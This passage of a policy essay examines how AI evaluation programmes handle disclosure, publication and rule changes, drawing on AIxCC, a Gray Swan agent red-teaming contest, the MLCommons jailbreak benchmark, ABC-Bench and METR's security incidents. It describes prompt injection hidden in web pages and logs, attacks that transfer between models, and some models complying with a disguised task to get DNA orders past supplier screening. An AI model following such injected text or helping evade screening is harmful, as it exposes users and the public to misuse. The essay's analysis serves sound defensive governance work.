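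The process also had two gaps. The 90-day deadline limits how long a vendor can take, but not how long the organisers can take to tell the vendor. Disclosure began shortly after the August final and was still under way when Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026. Some maintainers had fixed their defects before any report arrived. Woeste thinks this was because the teams had given them testing code that found the same bugs again. This was harmless, since the maintainers were the ones who rediscovered the bugs. The second gap was that four of the seven competing systems became freely available on the day of the results, when most maintainers can't have heard anything. An attacker could have run them on the same public software, and the average cost in the final was about $152 per task. Keeping the data private was sensible, but it gave less protection than it seemed to while the tools that had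 produced the data were public.

The other gap concerns the challenge items. A few of the scored defects were real ones that the organisers had come across while building the challenges. An unreported defect makes an excellent test item because no AI system can have seen it in training, but it loses that advantage once someone fixes it. A programme in this position therefore has a motive to delay its report. A strict rule would require it to notify the maintainer before using the defect.

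Disclosure continued after the prizes were awarded. DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on critically important software, and it tracked how they dealt with maintainers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. One team, FuzzingBrain, went on to find 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had patched 36 of them by the time of Woeste's account.

### When the weakness is in the model

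Competitions to attack AI systems produce a different kind of finding. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI held a public contest in which people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, competing for prizes totalling $171,800.

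The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, tools and a forbidden outcome, such as revealing private data or making an illegal purchase. The tools were simulated, so a successful attack harmed nobody. The entrants didn't know which model they were attacking. AI judges made the first ruling on each attempt, and human experts from the institute decided the harder appeals.

More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and entrants got every model to misbehave. Attacks typed into the chat worked in 5.7% of sessions, compared with 27.1% for attacks hidden in material that the agent read, such as a web page or a log file. The second figure is more worrying for ordinary users, who may not know that the page their agent is reading contains an attack.

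Successful attacks also tended to work on other models, especially if they had worked on one of the more resistant ones. One template, with small changes, caused rule violations in 58% of the scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model that anyone can download. So a programme that finds such an attack on one company's model has probably found a weakness in its competitors' models too. Telling only the first company leaves the others exposed, but telling everyone spreads the details to far more people before any fix exists, and nobody can protect every copy of Llama.

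The organisers kept the leaderboard for the resulting benchmark of 4,700 attacks private, partly to prevent misuse. But the paper describes the most common strategies, with examples that had worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the most robust models in the contest. Since attacks on robust models transfer best, these examples may most need an embargo. The paper's account of the challenge setup covers prizes and judging but does not mention a notice period, so it is unclear when each developer received the attacks on its own model. Developers that sponsored the contest could presumably have asked for them easily.

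An embargo of set length is also harder to apply here because a vulnerability can be partly patched. A developer can block one wording within a day and still be vulnerable to a paraphrase. The programme and the developer would have to agree beforehand on how to measure whether a patch works, such as by how often a fresh set of similar attacks succeeds.

### Flaw reports, legal protection and a clearing house

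An evaluator who wants to report a vulnerability to a developer privately may not know whom to contact, and may worry about being sued for running the test. Many terms of service prohibit "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, and these bans can cover a lot of ordinary safety research. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, summarise a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for dealing with these problems.

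They want evaluators to use a standard flaw report. It identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and names the policy the behaviour violates. For a flaw in a model's outputs, it also states how often relevant prompts produce the bad output. This would help with the problem of partial fixes, because a developer could measure the frequency again after making changes.

Developers would publish rules for testers and promise a safe harbour, meaning that they would not take legal action without evidence that a tester broke those rules. Contracted evaluators usually have permission already, so the promise matters more to university researchers running a benchmark and to people entering a competition. Competition organisers could obtain this promise from every developer whose systems are targeted before the contest opens.

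The most ambitious part is a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would receive reports and pass them to everyone affected. For a widely used model, this could include the developer, the sites that host it, the makers of apps that use it and government agencies. The public would be told later. The centre would set the embargo for sensitive flaws and help with requests to extend it. It would be well suited to handling attacks that work on many models, since no single evaluator can keep track of every product that contains a given model. But its large collection of unfixed flaws would be very attractive to thieves, and every extra recipient makes a leak more likely.

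There is little evidence that vendors have adopted the proposal. In September 2025, about half a year after it was made, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found that the largest group of AI vendors, 115 companies including Intel, Samsung and Zoom, had not updated their disclosure policies to address AI vulnerabilities. Some of these vendors may accept such reports anyway, as Cursor did, but a researcher can't know that in advance. OpenAI later took a step in the same direction by setting disclosure periods for its embedded assessors, though these cover only four invited organisations.

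### A flaw with no vendor

Tests can uncover flaws in mathematics that everyone uses. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods or name any algorithm.

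Every step of coordinated disclosure is harder in this situation. Outsiders can't confirm a secret result, and even a public one may be difficult to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that if an attack recovers a key in a few hours, the finder can share the code, but a claim to have sped up a very long calculation may need experts to examine the proof. There is also no vendor to notify, because the fix is for everyone to move to newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI, which know exactly what is wrong, plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Others will probably take longer, so a 90-day embargo would expire with most systems still exposed.

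A vague warning also has drawbacks. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies' discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The same day, one of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief (2026). Both statements could be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no details to help reconcile them. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets.

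Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, published an article the day before the joint statement, and the companies cited it in their support. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports caution about disclosing a discovery when people need time to assess it and protect themselves, but argues that slowing discovery itself is a mistake because nobody can confine a mathematical discovery to one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products and would benefit from greater demand for cryptography, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

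The distinction mattered in practice that week because the New York Times had reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). The joint statement announced no pause.

Goldwasser's point about containment also counts against long secrecy. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, so a third party may well do the same, and may not tell anyone. Goldwasser wanted the cryptographic research community involved alongside governments and AI companies, but the joint statement mentions consulting only the US government. Showing the details to a few outside cryptographers, including some from other countries, would allow independent checking without publishing an attack. More people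 could then leak the details, but the risk seems worth taking for a secret that may have to last for years.

Disclosure is much simpler when nobody relies on the broken system. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) openly described attacks on HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in production, so no embargo was needed to protect users.

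### What staff can settle by rule

Staff can handle most software defects under a standing rule, without asking a committee. The rule would require them to reproduce the defect, check it against the project's own definition of a security flaw, and notify the maintainers within a set time, perhaps two weeks. A 90-day embargo would start with that notice, and related logs and tools would stay private until it ended. The AI Cyber Challenge dealt with about two dozen real defects in roughly this way. The rule is useful mainly because it is set before anyone has an exciting result to announce. It also works for a weakness in a single AI system that runs only on its developer's servers, provided the testers and the developer have agreed on what counts as a fix. Findings that don't affect anything in use need no embargo.

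The committee should write or approve this rule and then decide the cases that it doesn't fit. One is a developer's request for more time, which staff will find hard to refuse, especially if the developer funds the programme. Another is an attack that works on several companies' models, where someone has to decide whom to tell first and how much to tell them. The committee should also decide whether to publish a working attack on a downloadable model, since no later fix will reach every copy.

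The committee needs to be involved from the first day if a test finds a flaw like the cryptographic ones. It would choose the outsiders who check the result, approve the wording of any public warning, and advise on a government's request to stop testing. It can't sensibly set a publication date, but it can schedule reviews of the secrecy, say every 90 days, and require staff to justify continuing it each time.

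Some of these decisions can't wait for a meeting. If attackers are already using a flaw, users may need a warning within hours, even if there is no fix yet. The programme could authorise one member, who is always on call, to approve an early warning. In less urgent cases, if the committee misses its deadline, staff would follow the standard rule if someone can fix the flaw and keep the details private if nobody can.

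## Publishing test materials and results

A programme that finds a single vulnerability can first tell the people able to fix it, but it can't release a benchmark this way because benchmarks are meant to compare systems in public. In July 2026 the research group FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to get past their safeguards. Such a ranking helps buyers and puts pressure on the developers near the bottom, but it also shows attackers which model to try first.

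Publishing test items carries its own risks. Attackers can copy working attack prompts instead of writing them. Developers can also train on published items, deliberately or because the items end up in the web pages they collect, which raises a system's score without improving the system. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *LLM Olympiad*, cite an experiment with GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on a new set that researchers wrote in the same style.

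However, outsiders can't correct a test that they can't see. Cruz and Aji also describe a different team's corrections to GSM8k. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B had made the same number of errors on the original problems, but Llama made eight times as many on the corrected ones. The faults in the test had hidden a large difference between the two models, and an outside team could fix them only because the problems were public.

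### The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities that runs shared AI benchmarks, had to balance these concerns in October 2026, when it released a test of how well AI systems resist jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test and the reasoning behind its release.

The team tested eight open-weight systems, which anybody can download. It started with 264 "seed" prompts, which are plain requests for something harmful. There were 24 for each of eleven hazards, such as violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and privacy. The team gave each system the seeds as written and again disguised with known jailbreak techniques. An automated judge made of several language models then scored each answer on whether it treated the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gave practical help. For most hazards,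 an answer counted as unsafe if it got the top score on either scale.

The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under jailbreak attacks. The increase was about 21 percentage points for the three smallest systems, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe answers under attack. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether those three resist jailbreaks, fail to understand the disguised requests, or produce answers that confuse the judge. Violent crime had the largest increase of any hazard, from 1.56% to 16.67%, so a system that nearly always refuses plain requests may still be easy to fool.

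### What MLCommons published and withheld

Nobody can take back a published result, so the team treated every release as irreversible. It also judged materials by their worst realistic harm rather than their typical harm. Under this standard, a set of weapons prompts is judged by what the rare person who wants a weapon could do with it, even though most people who download it are probably researchers or just curious.

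For each hazard, the team considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. It also considered how skilled the likely attackers were and whether they mainly lacked information or physical materials. The last question can completely change the assessment, since a leaked explanation adds little if the main obstacle is a rare ingredient.

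| Material | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each system's overall grade and its gap under attack; results by hazard and by type of attack, pooled across all eight systems | Each system's results by hazard and by type of attack |
| Attacks | The categories of attack and how they work | Which attacks the team used, the disguised prompts and the code |
| Automated judge | Its stages, scoring rules and measured error rates | The models inside it, their prompts and the decision thresholds |

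Indiscriminate weapons and child sexual exploitation received the closest scrutiny. For weapons, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than a figure pooled across systems. For child sexual exploitation, it expects to publish results for each system in future, even though this is the only category whose content has no lawful purpose. Child-safety experts advised that these results would help organisations that respond to this abuse, a benefit that staff working alone could easily have missed.

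It is debatable how much the secrecy hinders attackers. The seeds came from a public set of about 12,000 practice prompts, and the attacks came from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so a determined person could rebuild many of the disguised prompts. That person would not have the benefit of the team's tuning, which involved trying several versions of each attack and keeping the most successful. Secrecy probably does more to stop developers from training on the exact prompts.

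Before publication, MLCommons sent preliminary results and its disclosure plan to members of its working group and to outside experts. It received comments from people working on an international standard, and child-safety experts in Europe and North America reviewed its approach to the child-safety category. It gave developers 14 days' notice under its existing benchmarking policy.

This was structured consultation, and the paper describes no standing committee with the power to delay or refuse a release. The advice had some influence, since MLCommons adopted a condition that a member organisation had proposed. But one of the paper's contributors works at Google DeepMind, and Google made two of the eight systems. There is no sign that this affected the release. Still, any developer would rather have a bad result for its own model pooled with those of seven others, so it would be better if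 people without a model in the test approved decisions about pooling results.

### Why 24 prompts were too few

MLCommons adopted the condition that sensitive results must be accurate. It will publish a system's result for a particular hazard only with a margin of error, and version 1.0 could not provide a very meaningful one.

The sampling part of the problem is simple to work out. If a system gives unsafe answers to a share *p* of *n* independent prompts, the approximate 95% margin of error is

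1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 24 prompts and an observed unsafe rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8/24), or about 16 percentage points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. MLCommons grades each system by comparing its unsafe rate with that of a reference system. If the reference rate were also 20%, a system at 4% would earn "Very Good" and one at 36% only "Fair", with "Good" in between. A developer could lose customers because of which 24 prompts the team happened to choose.

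Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 246 prompts per hazard, roughly ten times as many. MLCommons does publish grades by hazard for each system in its ordinary safety benchmark. That benchmark's private test set has about 12,000 prompts, or around 1,000 per hazard if they are evenly spread, which would give a margin of about 2.5 points.

Attacking the same seed in several ways narrows the margin less than the formula predicts. If all eleven attacks that MLCommons counted were used on all 24 seeds, each system would give 264 answers per hazard, and the formula would put the margin at about 5 points. But those answers aren't independent, because a request that gets through with one attack is probably more likely to get through with another. The real margin would be between 5 and 16 points.

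The figures without attacks are even harder to split up by system. Eight systems each answered 24 prompts per hazard, giving 192 answers, so the 1.56% rate for violent crime corresponds to three unsafe answers. Readers would learn almost nothing about any one system from a breakdown of three answers, and one mistake by the judge would change a system's rate by about 4 percentage points.

The judge makes mistakes, and the formula doesn't account for them. On a sample of answers that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The judge gives only a yes or no, without a confidence level, so MLCommons couldn't include this uncertainty in a margin of error.

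The 37.9% figure can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged that share of safe answers throughout, it would have called at least 37.9% of all answers unsafe, but the actual rates were 11.08% and 18.65%. The labelled sample must therefore differ from the full test in some important way, and the published figures don't show how large the judge's error was there. Readers can notice this problem only because MLCommons published the error rates, which is a good reason for other programmes to publish theirs.

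It is less clear that the overall results were ready to publish. In version 0.5, a draft from October 2025, MLCommons kept the systems anonymous and warned that the judge's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. Version 1.0 names the systems, although the judge's error is still above target. Maple and colleagues think the judge is stable enough to compare systems with each other, but acknowledge that its errors may vary between systems. Even with all 264 prompts, the sampling margin on an 11% unsafe rate is nearly 4 percentage points, so the 3.3-point gap published for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B could be mostly chance.

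Other programmes publish more. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives results on chemical and biological misuse for each of 54 named models, but keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. In November 2026 it put the chance of one attempt getting past the chemical safeguards at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. Publishing such results seems easier to defend for models like these two, which their developers can still fix, than for the downloadable models that MLCommons tested.

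### Omitting one prompt, or sealing them all

A programme can also publish most of a benchmark and leave out the dangerous part. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether AI agents can do practical biology. Its three tasks are designing pieces of DNA that will join together, writing code for a laboratory robot, and getting a DNA order past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. The paper prints the prompts for the first two tasks but omits the screening prompt "for safety reasons".

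The wording of that prompt is sensitive because the team wrote it to hide the task's malicious purpose from the model. Several models detected this purpose and refused, but others complied, so publishing the prompt would have given attackers wording that still works on some systems. Despite the omission, companies have been able to use the screening task to test their models before release, but an ordinary reader can't reproduce the most worrying result.

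However, the paper names each model and gives its score on the screening task. The best model scored 0.78, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts, and three models refused every time. Omitting the prompt therefore deals with only part of the risk, because readers can still learn which models are both capable and willing. MLCommons pools this kind of detail for weapons. There is a case for publishing each model's results, since governments and DNA suppliers need to know how far these abilities have spread.

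Liu and colleagues defend the release partly by saying that the tasks test abilities "already documented in public literature". But elsewhere they report that the screening task has no published protocol and that the methods it needs are not in the literature. The defence therefore works for the other two tasks but not for the screening task, which needs it most. This gap in the argument doesn't make the release a mistake, but a reviewer from outside the team would have had a good chance of catching it.

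Cruz and Aji propose an LLM Olympiad in which organisers would keep the tasks, and even the types of task, secret until entrants had committed to a final version of their systems. The organisers would then run every entry in the same way and release the tasks, the scoring code and the testing software. Nobody has run such an event yet.

The organisers would publish a hash of the sealed file to show that they hadn't changed the tasks after seeing the entries. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. Outsiders could compare the released file with the original hash, which would reveal any changes to the tasks but not whether the tasks were good. If the tasks stayed secret, an auditor could still use the hash to confirm that the file they were shown was the one the organisers used.

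Cruz and Aji suggest delaying the release of tasks that reveal security weaknesses, redacting the parts an attacker could reuse, or using coordinated disclosure. Redaction is the better choice for attacks on downloadable models, since a delay won't get every copy fixed.

The proposal has two practical difficulties. Organisers who have promised to release everything will find it awkward to hold something back, so they would need to announce in advance which kinds of task are exempt. Sealing also gives the questions weak protection when a model runs only on a company's servers, because the organisers have to send the company the questions to test the model. MLCommons left such models out of version 1.0 partly to keep control of its prompts.

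Cruz and Aji also want different people to set the rules and release plan, choose the tasks, run the tests and write the report. The first group, which they call a steering committee, would be more of a standing body than anything MLCommons or the ABC-Bench team describes. But it would help run the event, so it would not have the independence a safety committee needs.

### The objection that secrecy shields weak methods

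A programme that keeps its materials private can hide poor work, even unintentionally. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) complained in *HELM Safety* that the UK's AI institute had published results for five models without naming them, and that other researchers could not corroborate tests by evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that developers' reports on dangerous capabilities often omitted basic details of their methods.

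Private tests are likely to contain errors. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that as many as one in twenty of the benchmarks examined by Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong were invalid. If faults are that common in public benchmarks, they are probably no rarer in private tests, and they may last longer there because fewer people can check them.

The jailbreak benchmark had an error that outsiders could hardly have found, because the list of attacks is secret. One of the attacks used a version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B to write prompts, and the same model was among the eight tested, which may have made it look weaker than it is. MLCommons' rules exclude such overlaps, but the team noticed this one only after running the tests. It kept the result, disclosed the problem, and calculated that removing the attack would not change the model's grade. The disclosure was honest, but the public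 had to rely entirely on MLCommons to report its own mistake.

The usual response is controlled access, which lets trusted reviewers examine sensitive material that is kept from the public. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving the omitted details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. MLCommons has partly done this. It keeps the prompts, answers, human labels and scoring records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one member organisation has reviewed the code for the attacks. But its paper doesn't name the reviewer or give the findings, and a member of the consortium is not really independent. A signed paragraph on what the reviewer examined and whether anything looked wrong would have been much more convincing, without revealing any of the attacks.

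### METR's security incidents

Controlled access also depends on whether the programme can keep its private material secure. METR is a useful test case because it took security seriously and then published an account of what went wrong. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (February 2026) described preapproved devices, layered access controls and security audits at least once a year. Researchers could see a model's outputs only if they had permission to work with that model.

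The following month an attacker stole one of its keys, according to METR (2026). A researcher had been running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written with AI help. A fault in the app silently switched off the login check. The attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the code that gives a program access to a company's models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often produce heavy traffic and strange errors, and the free credits had no spending limit. METR's internal barriers did limit the damage, because the researcher had no access to sensitive data and the key worked only for public models.

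The second incident is closer to what would worry an auditor. In May, attackers made heavy use of AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR's public viewer for test transcripts had a bug that could expose unpublished evaluation data. The database behind the viewer should have held nothing sensitive, but someone had accidentally included some outputs from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had probed that part of the system in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or taken private data. METR had taken the viewer's faulty component offline when it learned of the attackers, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

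METR has since separated its public applications from its internal systems, hired a security lead, and introduced a security review for apps researchers want to make public. These fixes seem sensible, but the incidents still weaken the case for controlled access. Ordinary mistakes had put a key on a personal server and private data in the wrong database, so nobody had to defeat the access rules. METR also employs specialists and has far more money than most teams running university benchmarks, so those teams are unlikely to do better.

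Controlled access is still better than publishing everything or letting nobody check, but a programme should plan for a leak. Auditors can examine the most dangerous items on the programme's own machines instead of receiving copies, since each copy could leak. Public viewers should run on systems that have never held private data. The programme can also delete material that nobody needs for checking a result, such as a model's full answer to a weapons question when a score and a short expert note would do. If leaking an item would be catastrophic, it may be better not to create it at all.

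### Releasing in stages

A programme can always publish more later, but, as MLCommons points out, it can't take anything back. In doubtful cases, it therefore makes sense to start with pooled results and the method, and to add detail once the measurements are good enough. The danger is that the programme never adds the detail, particularly if it would embarrass a member or a funder. Setting a date for reconsidering each item would help. MLCommons has said it will revisit its approach for version 1.1.

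None of these programmes describes a safety committee that made the decision. Such a committee would be most useful before anyone had seen the scores, when it could set the smallest sample that justifies naming a system, decide which hazards to report only as pooled figures, and choose an outside reviewer whose statement will be published with the results. Once the scores are in, staff will know which developers would benefit from each choice, and so will any developers who have seen a draft.

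## Changes to the rules

When staff change the rules during a competition, they often know which entrants will gain. New rules can also change what entrants learn to build. For safety purposes, a rule change is any change to scoring, prizes, permitted tools, access to models, allowed targets, eligibility or publication terms, even if the organisers call it a clarification.

### Fairness, safety or both

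Some rule changes affect only fairness. If a programme starts breaking ties by speed instead of accuracy, a different entrant may win, but nobody outside the contest is worse off. Other changes affect only safety, such as adding a rule that all entrants must delete their copies of working attacks after the contest. A safety committee has no particular reason to review a new tie-break, but it should review the deletion rule, especially if somebody proposes to drop it.

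Many changes affect both, and the wording doesn't always make this obvious. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, for example, the *AIxCC Semifinal Competition (ASC) Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2024) barred entrants from using AI models they had trained themselves. The *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025) allowed such models if the organisers approved them at least seven days before the round and could reproduce them.

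Allowing custom models raised a question of fairness, since it favoured teams that could afford to train them, but it also created a safety risk. Entrants had to release everything they built for the contest under an open licence, including a custom model's weights, the numbers that make it work. Anybody could then download a model trained to help find software flaws. The danger was probably slight, because only Team Atlanta used custom models, and those were small, according to *AIxCC finals* (2025) by Trail of Bits, the security company that finished second. A reviewer who read the rule on tools but not the rule on publication would have missed the risk.

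Competing systems had no internet access in the semifinal, but in the final they could reach approved AI models and whatever they needed to build the software under test. This probably made the final more realistic, but a system might also use any permitted connection to escape its test environment.

### How points steer entrants

Suppose entrant A finds 10 vulnerabilities and repairs 2, while entrant B finds 6 and repairs 6. The winner depends entirely on the points.

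| Points per find | Points per repair | Entrant A | Entrant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 24 |

If a find earns *f* points and a repair earns *r*, A's total is 10*f* + 2*r* and B's is 6*f* + 6*r*. A leads by 4(*f* − *r*), so A wins whenever a find earns more than a repair.

In a contest that lasts for years, entrants will build whichever skill earns the most points. Finding flaws helps attackers as much as defenders, while repairing them mostly helps defenders. A scoring change is therefore partly a safety decision, even when it looks technical.

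DARPA's final used the ratio in the last row, so at full points B would have beaten A there too. The semifinal favoured repairs in a different way, by combining the total for finds, *V*, and the total for repairs, *P*, as

*α* log₁₀(1 + *V*/*α*) + *βP*,

where *α* and *β* are constants. Because of the logarithm, each further find adds less than the one before, while every repair adds the same amount. With *α* = 10, chosen only for illustration, the first ten finds add about 3.0 points and the next ten only about 1.8.

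Teams' strategies closely followed the scoring rules, according to *SoK*, Zhang and colleagues' study of the competition. Duplicate proofs of a flaw carried no accuracy penalty, so every team submitted its proofs as soon as it could. In the semifinal, a team had to prove a flaw before it could score for repairing it. The final dropped this condition, and three of the seven finalists built systems that tried to patch flaws they hadn't proved.

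The final also required each patch to withstand every crashing input that any team had found for the flaw. This is a good test of a repair, but it gave teams a reason to produce more attacks. As Trail of Bits pointed out, a team could use its own crashing inputs to defeat rivals' patches and lower their accuracy.

### The AI Cyber Challenge's revisions

AIxCC took public comments on its draft semifinal rules from 13 December 2023 to 15 January 2024. Trail of Bits objected in *Our thoughts on AIxCC's competition format* (2024) that the organisers seemed to be planting old, publicly known flaws, which commercial AI models might have memorised. It also wanted at least 65% of the challenges to come from software projects that the organisers kept secret beforehand, so that teams couldn't specialise.

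The revised rules partly addressed the company's objections. They limited known flaws to less than a third of those planted, but the organisers confirmed that Linux and Jenkins, two projects they had already announced, would appear. In the final, the organisers kept every project secret until the round began and wrote most of the flaws by hand. It isn't clear how much of this was due to the company's comments, but by then the organisers had largely met its main objections.

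DARPA told entrants why it made each of its main changes to the semifinal rules. It stopped awarding points for tidy code so that teams would concentrate on finding and fixing flaws. It lifted a ban on comparing different versions of the code because this is a common and valid technique.

The last revision before the final was less clear. DARPA issued it on 6 June 2025, 20 days before the scored round and a day after the last of three practice rounds opened. The change log lists "Scoring updates and clarifications" without giving reasons. One revised part defines which submissions count as inaccurate, and that definition turned out to be very important.

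The organisers multiplied a team's score on each challenge by 1 − (1 − *r*)⁴, where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. A team with half its submissions wrong lost about 6%, and one with 60% wrong lost about 13%. Based on the figures in *SoK*, Theori would have scored 227.0 without these penalties, ahead of Trail of Bits on 220.0. With the penalties, Theori scored 210.7 and came third, behind Trail of Bits on 219.4. Under the prizes announced in 2024, second place was worth $1.5 million more than third.

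The organisers had run practice rounds with all seven finalists before DARPA revised the rules, so they could have known which teams were prone to bursts of invalid submissions. Such bursts on a few challenges caused most of Theori's penalty. Nothing suggests that DARPA wrote the revision to hurt Theori, but a written reason for each change would have protected the organisers from suspicion.

DARPA promised 30 days' notice of practical details such as budgets and the number of challenges, but it made no such promise about scoring and reserved the right to introduce new rules at any time. If a problem came up during a round, DARPA's leadership could settle it or give the teams a list of options, which they would have 24 hours to consider before voting. A team vote seems a decent way to resolve a dispute about fairness, but it would be a poor way to resolve one about safety, because the people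 who maintain or use the software at risk have no vote.

Teams had mixed experiences of the changes. Trail of Bits welcomed the final's larger budgets and freer choice of tools in *Kicking off AIxCC's Finals with Buttercup* (2025), expecting them to produce systems closer to practical security products. Zhang and colleagues, several of whom competed or helped to organise the contest, acknowledge that changing rules added to the pressure on teams over two demanding years.

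Rule changes also make results harder to compare. DARPA reported that teams found 86% of the planted flaws in the final, up from 37% in the semifinal, and patched 68% of those they found, up from 25%. Much of the improvement was probably real, but the final also had fewer teams, more time, bigger budgets and different scoring.

### Rules on AI use in hacking contests

Capture-the-flag contests were designed for people, but AI agents can now solve many of their challenges. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at one event, Insomni'hack, used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges. Organisers have sometimes been slow to notice. The organisers of a university contest for beginners told the researchers that they needed no AI policy because the models weren't much help. The researchers later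 built an agent that solved 20 of the contest's challenges in under ten minutes.

Contests have chosen different rules on AI. LakeCTF, an in-person event, banned AI, search engines and even automatic code completion. The 2026 qualifiers for DEF CON's contest let players use AI, but not to solve a challenge outright, and let them declare themselves "no-AI", "low-AI" or "human-led". KalmarCTF kept a separate scoreboard for players who said they used no AI, but offered them no prizes. DiceCTF had no policy, so serious competitors more or less had to use AI.

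Rules are much easier to enforce when everyone is in one room. At finals run by the UK Cyber Team, players used locked-down laptops with copy and paste disabled. One player still reached an AI feature through a search page, but network monitoring caught it. RitzSec, which ran its contest online, allowed limited AI use and afterwards banned about a hundred teams for breaking the rules.

RitzSec's organisers combined several kinds of evidence. They required teams in line for a prize to explain their solutions in writing, interviewed the top teams about the hardest challenges, and looked for invented answers of a kind that models produce but people almost never do. They used suspiciously fast solutions only to decide where to look. The approach is careful, but the line between limited help and full automation is blurry, so it would be sensible to let banned teams appeal to someone who didn't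 make the original decision.

These rules are mainly about fairness, since the targets are artificial, but they also determine whether a contest rewards people for building autonomous hacking agents. Macaulay and colleagues report that one team spent about $8,000 on AI credits at a single event. They also want players to disclose afterwards which tools they used and, where useful, which prompts. Disclosure would help beginners learn and is harmless for most puzzles. But some challenges recreate flaws in real products, and a prompt that solves one of those should go through the same checks as any other attack before release.

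### Replacing tests and giving notice

Benchmarks also have to change because their questions can leak. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs puzzle-like reasoning tests, has to send test items to AI companies' servers to evaluate their models. It requires the companies not to keep the data, but its *Official Testing Policy* acknowledges that some items may leak over time. ARC Prize therefore calls this set "semi-private" and releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year. For its prize competition, it keeps another set that only a few trusted parties can see.

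ARC Prize compares scores on its public and semi-private tasks to detect leaks, and treats a narrowing gap as a warning sign. This works when the public tasks are easier, because models that have seen the semi-private tasks will score higher on them, which narrows the gap. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, the public tasks are harder, so a leak would widen the gap instead. Staff should check that warning signs still work whenever they replace a test.

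ARC Prize may test a model on ARC-AGI-3 both with a minimal set-up that is the same for every company and with the company's own features for managing long tasks. It reports the two results separately, so it can accept new tools and still compare models on the same set-up.

A panel of three outside academics reviews ARC Prize's methods, data security and publication standards, but not every result. It also advises the board when somebody appears to have cheated. This is the closest any of these programmes comes to independent review of its rules. But the panel considers whether scores are trustworthy, not whether testing causes harm, and the policy gives it no power to block a rule change.

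MLCommons says its benchmarking policy, which determines which systems it tests, balances keeping results up to date with giving developers a practice test and notice that their systems will be included. Notice, which was 14 days for the jailbreak benchmark, gives developers time to fix real problems, but also time to tune their systems for the test. This is a particular concern because the online practice test for AILuminate, MLCommons' safety benchmark, uses the same private evaluator as the official test.

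MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* allow comparisons between official results only if they come from the same version and language, which avoids the problem with DARPA's percentages. They also ban publishing unofficial results. This ban stops developers from advertising flattering practice scores, but it would also stop an outside researcher from publishing a worrying one. Changing the ban would therefore affect both fairness and safety.

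### Monitoring boards in clinical trials

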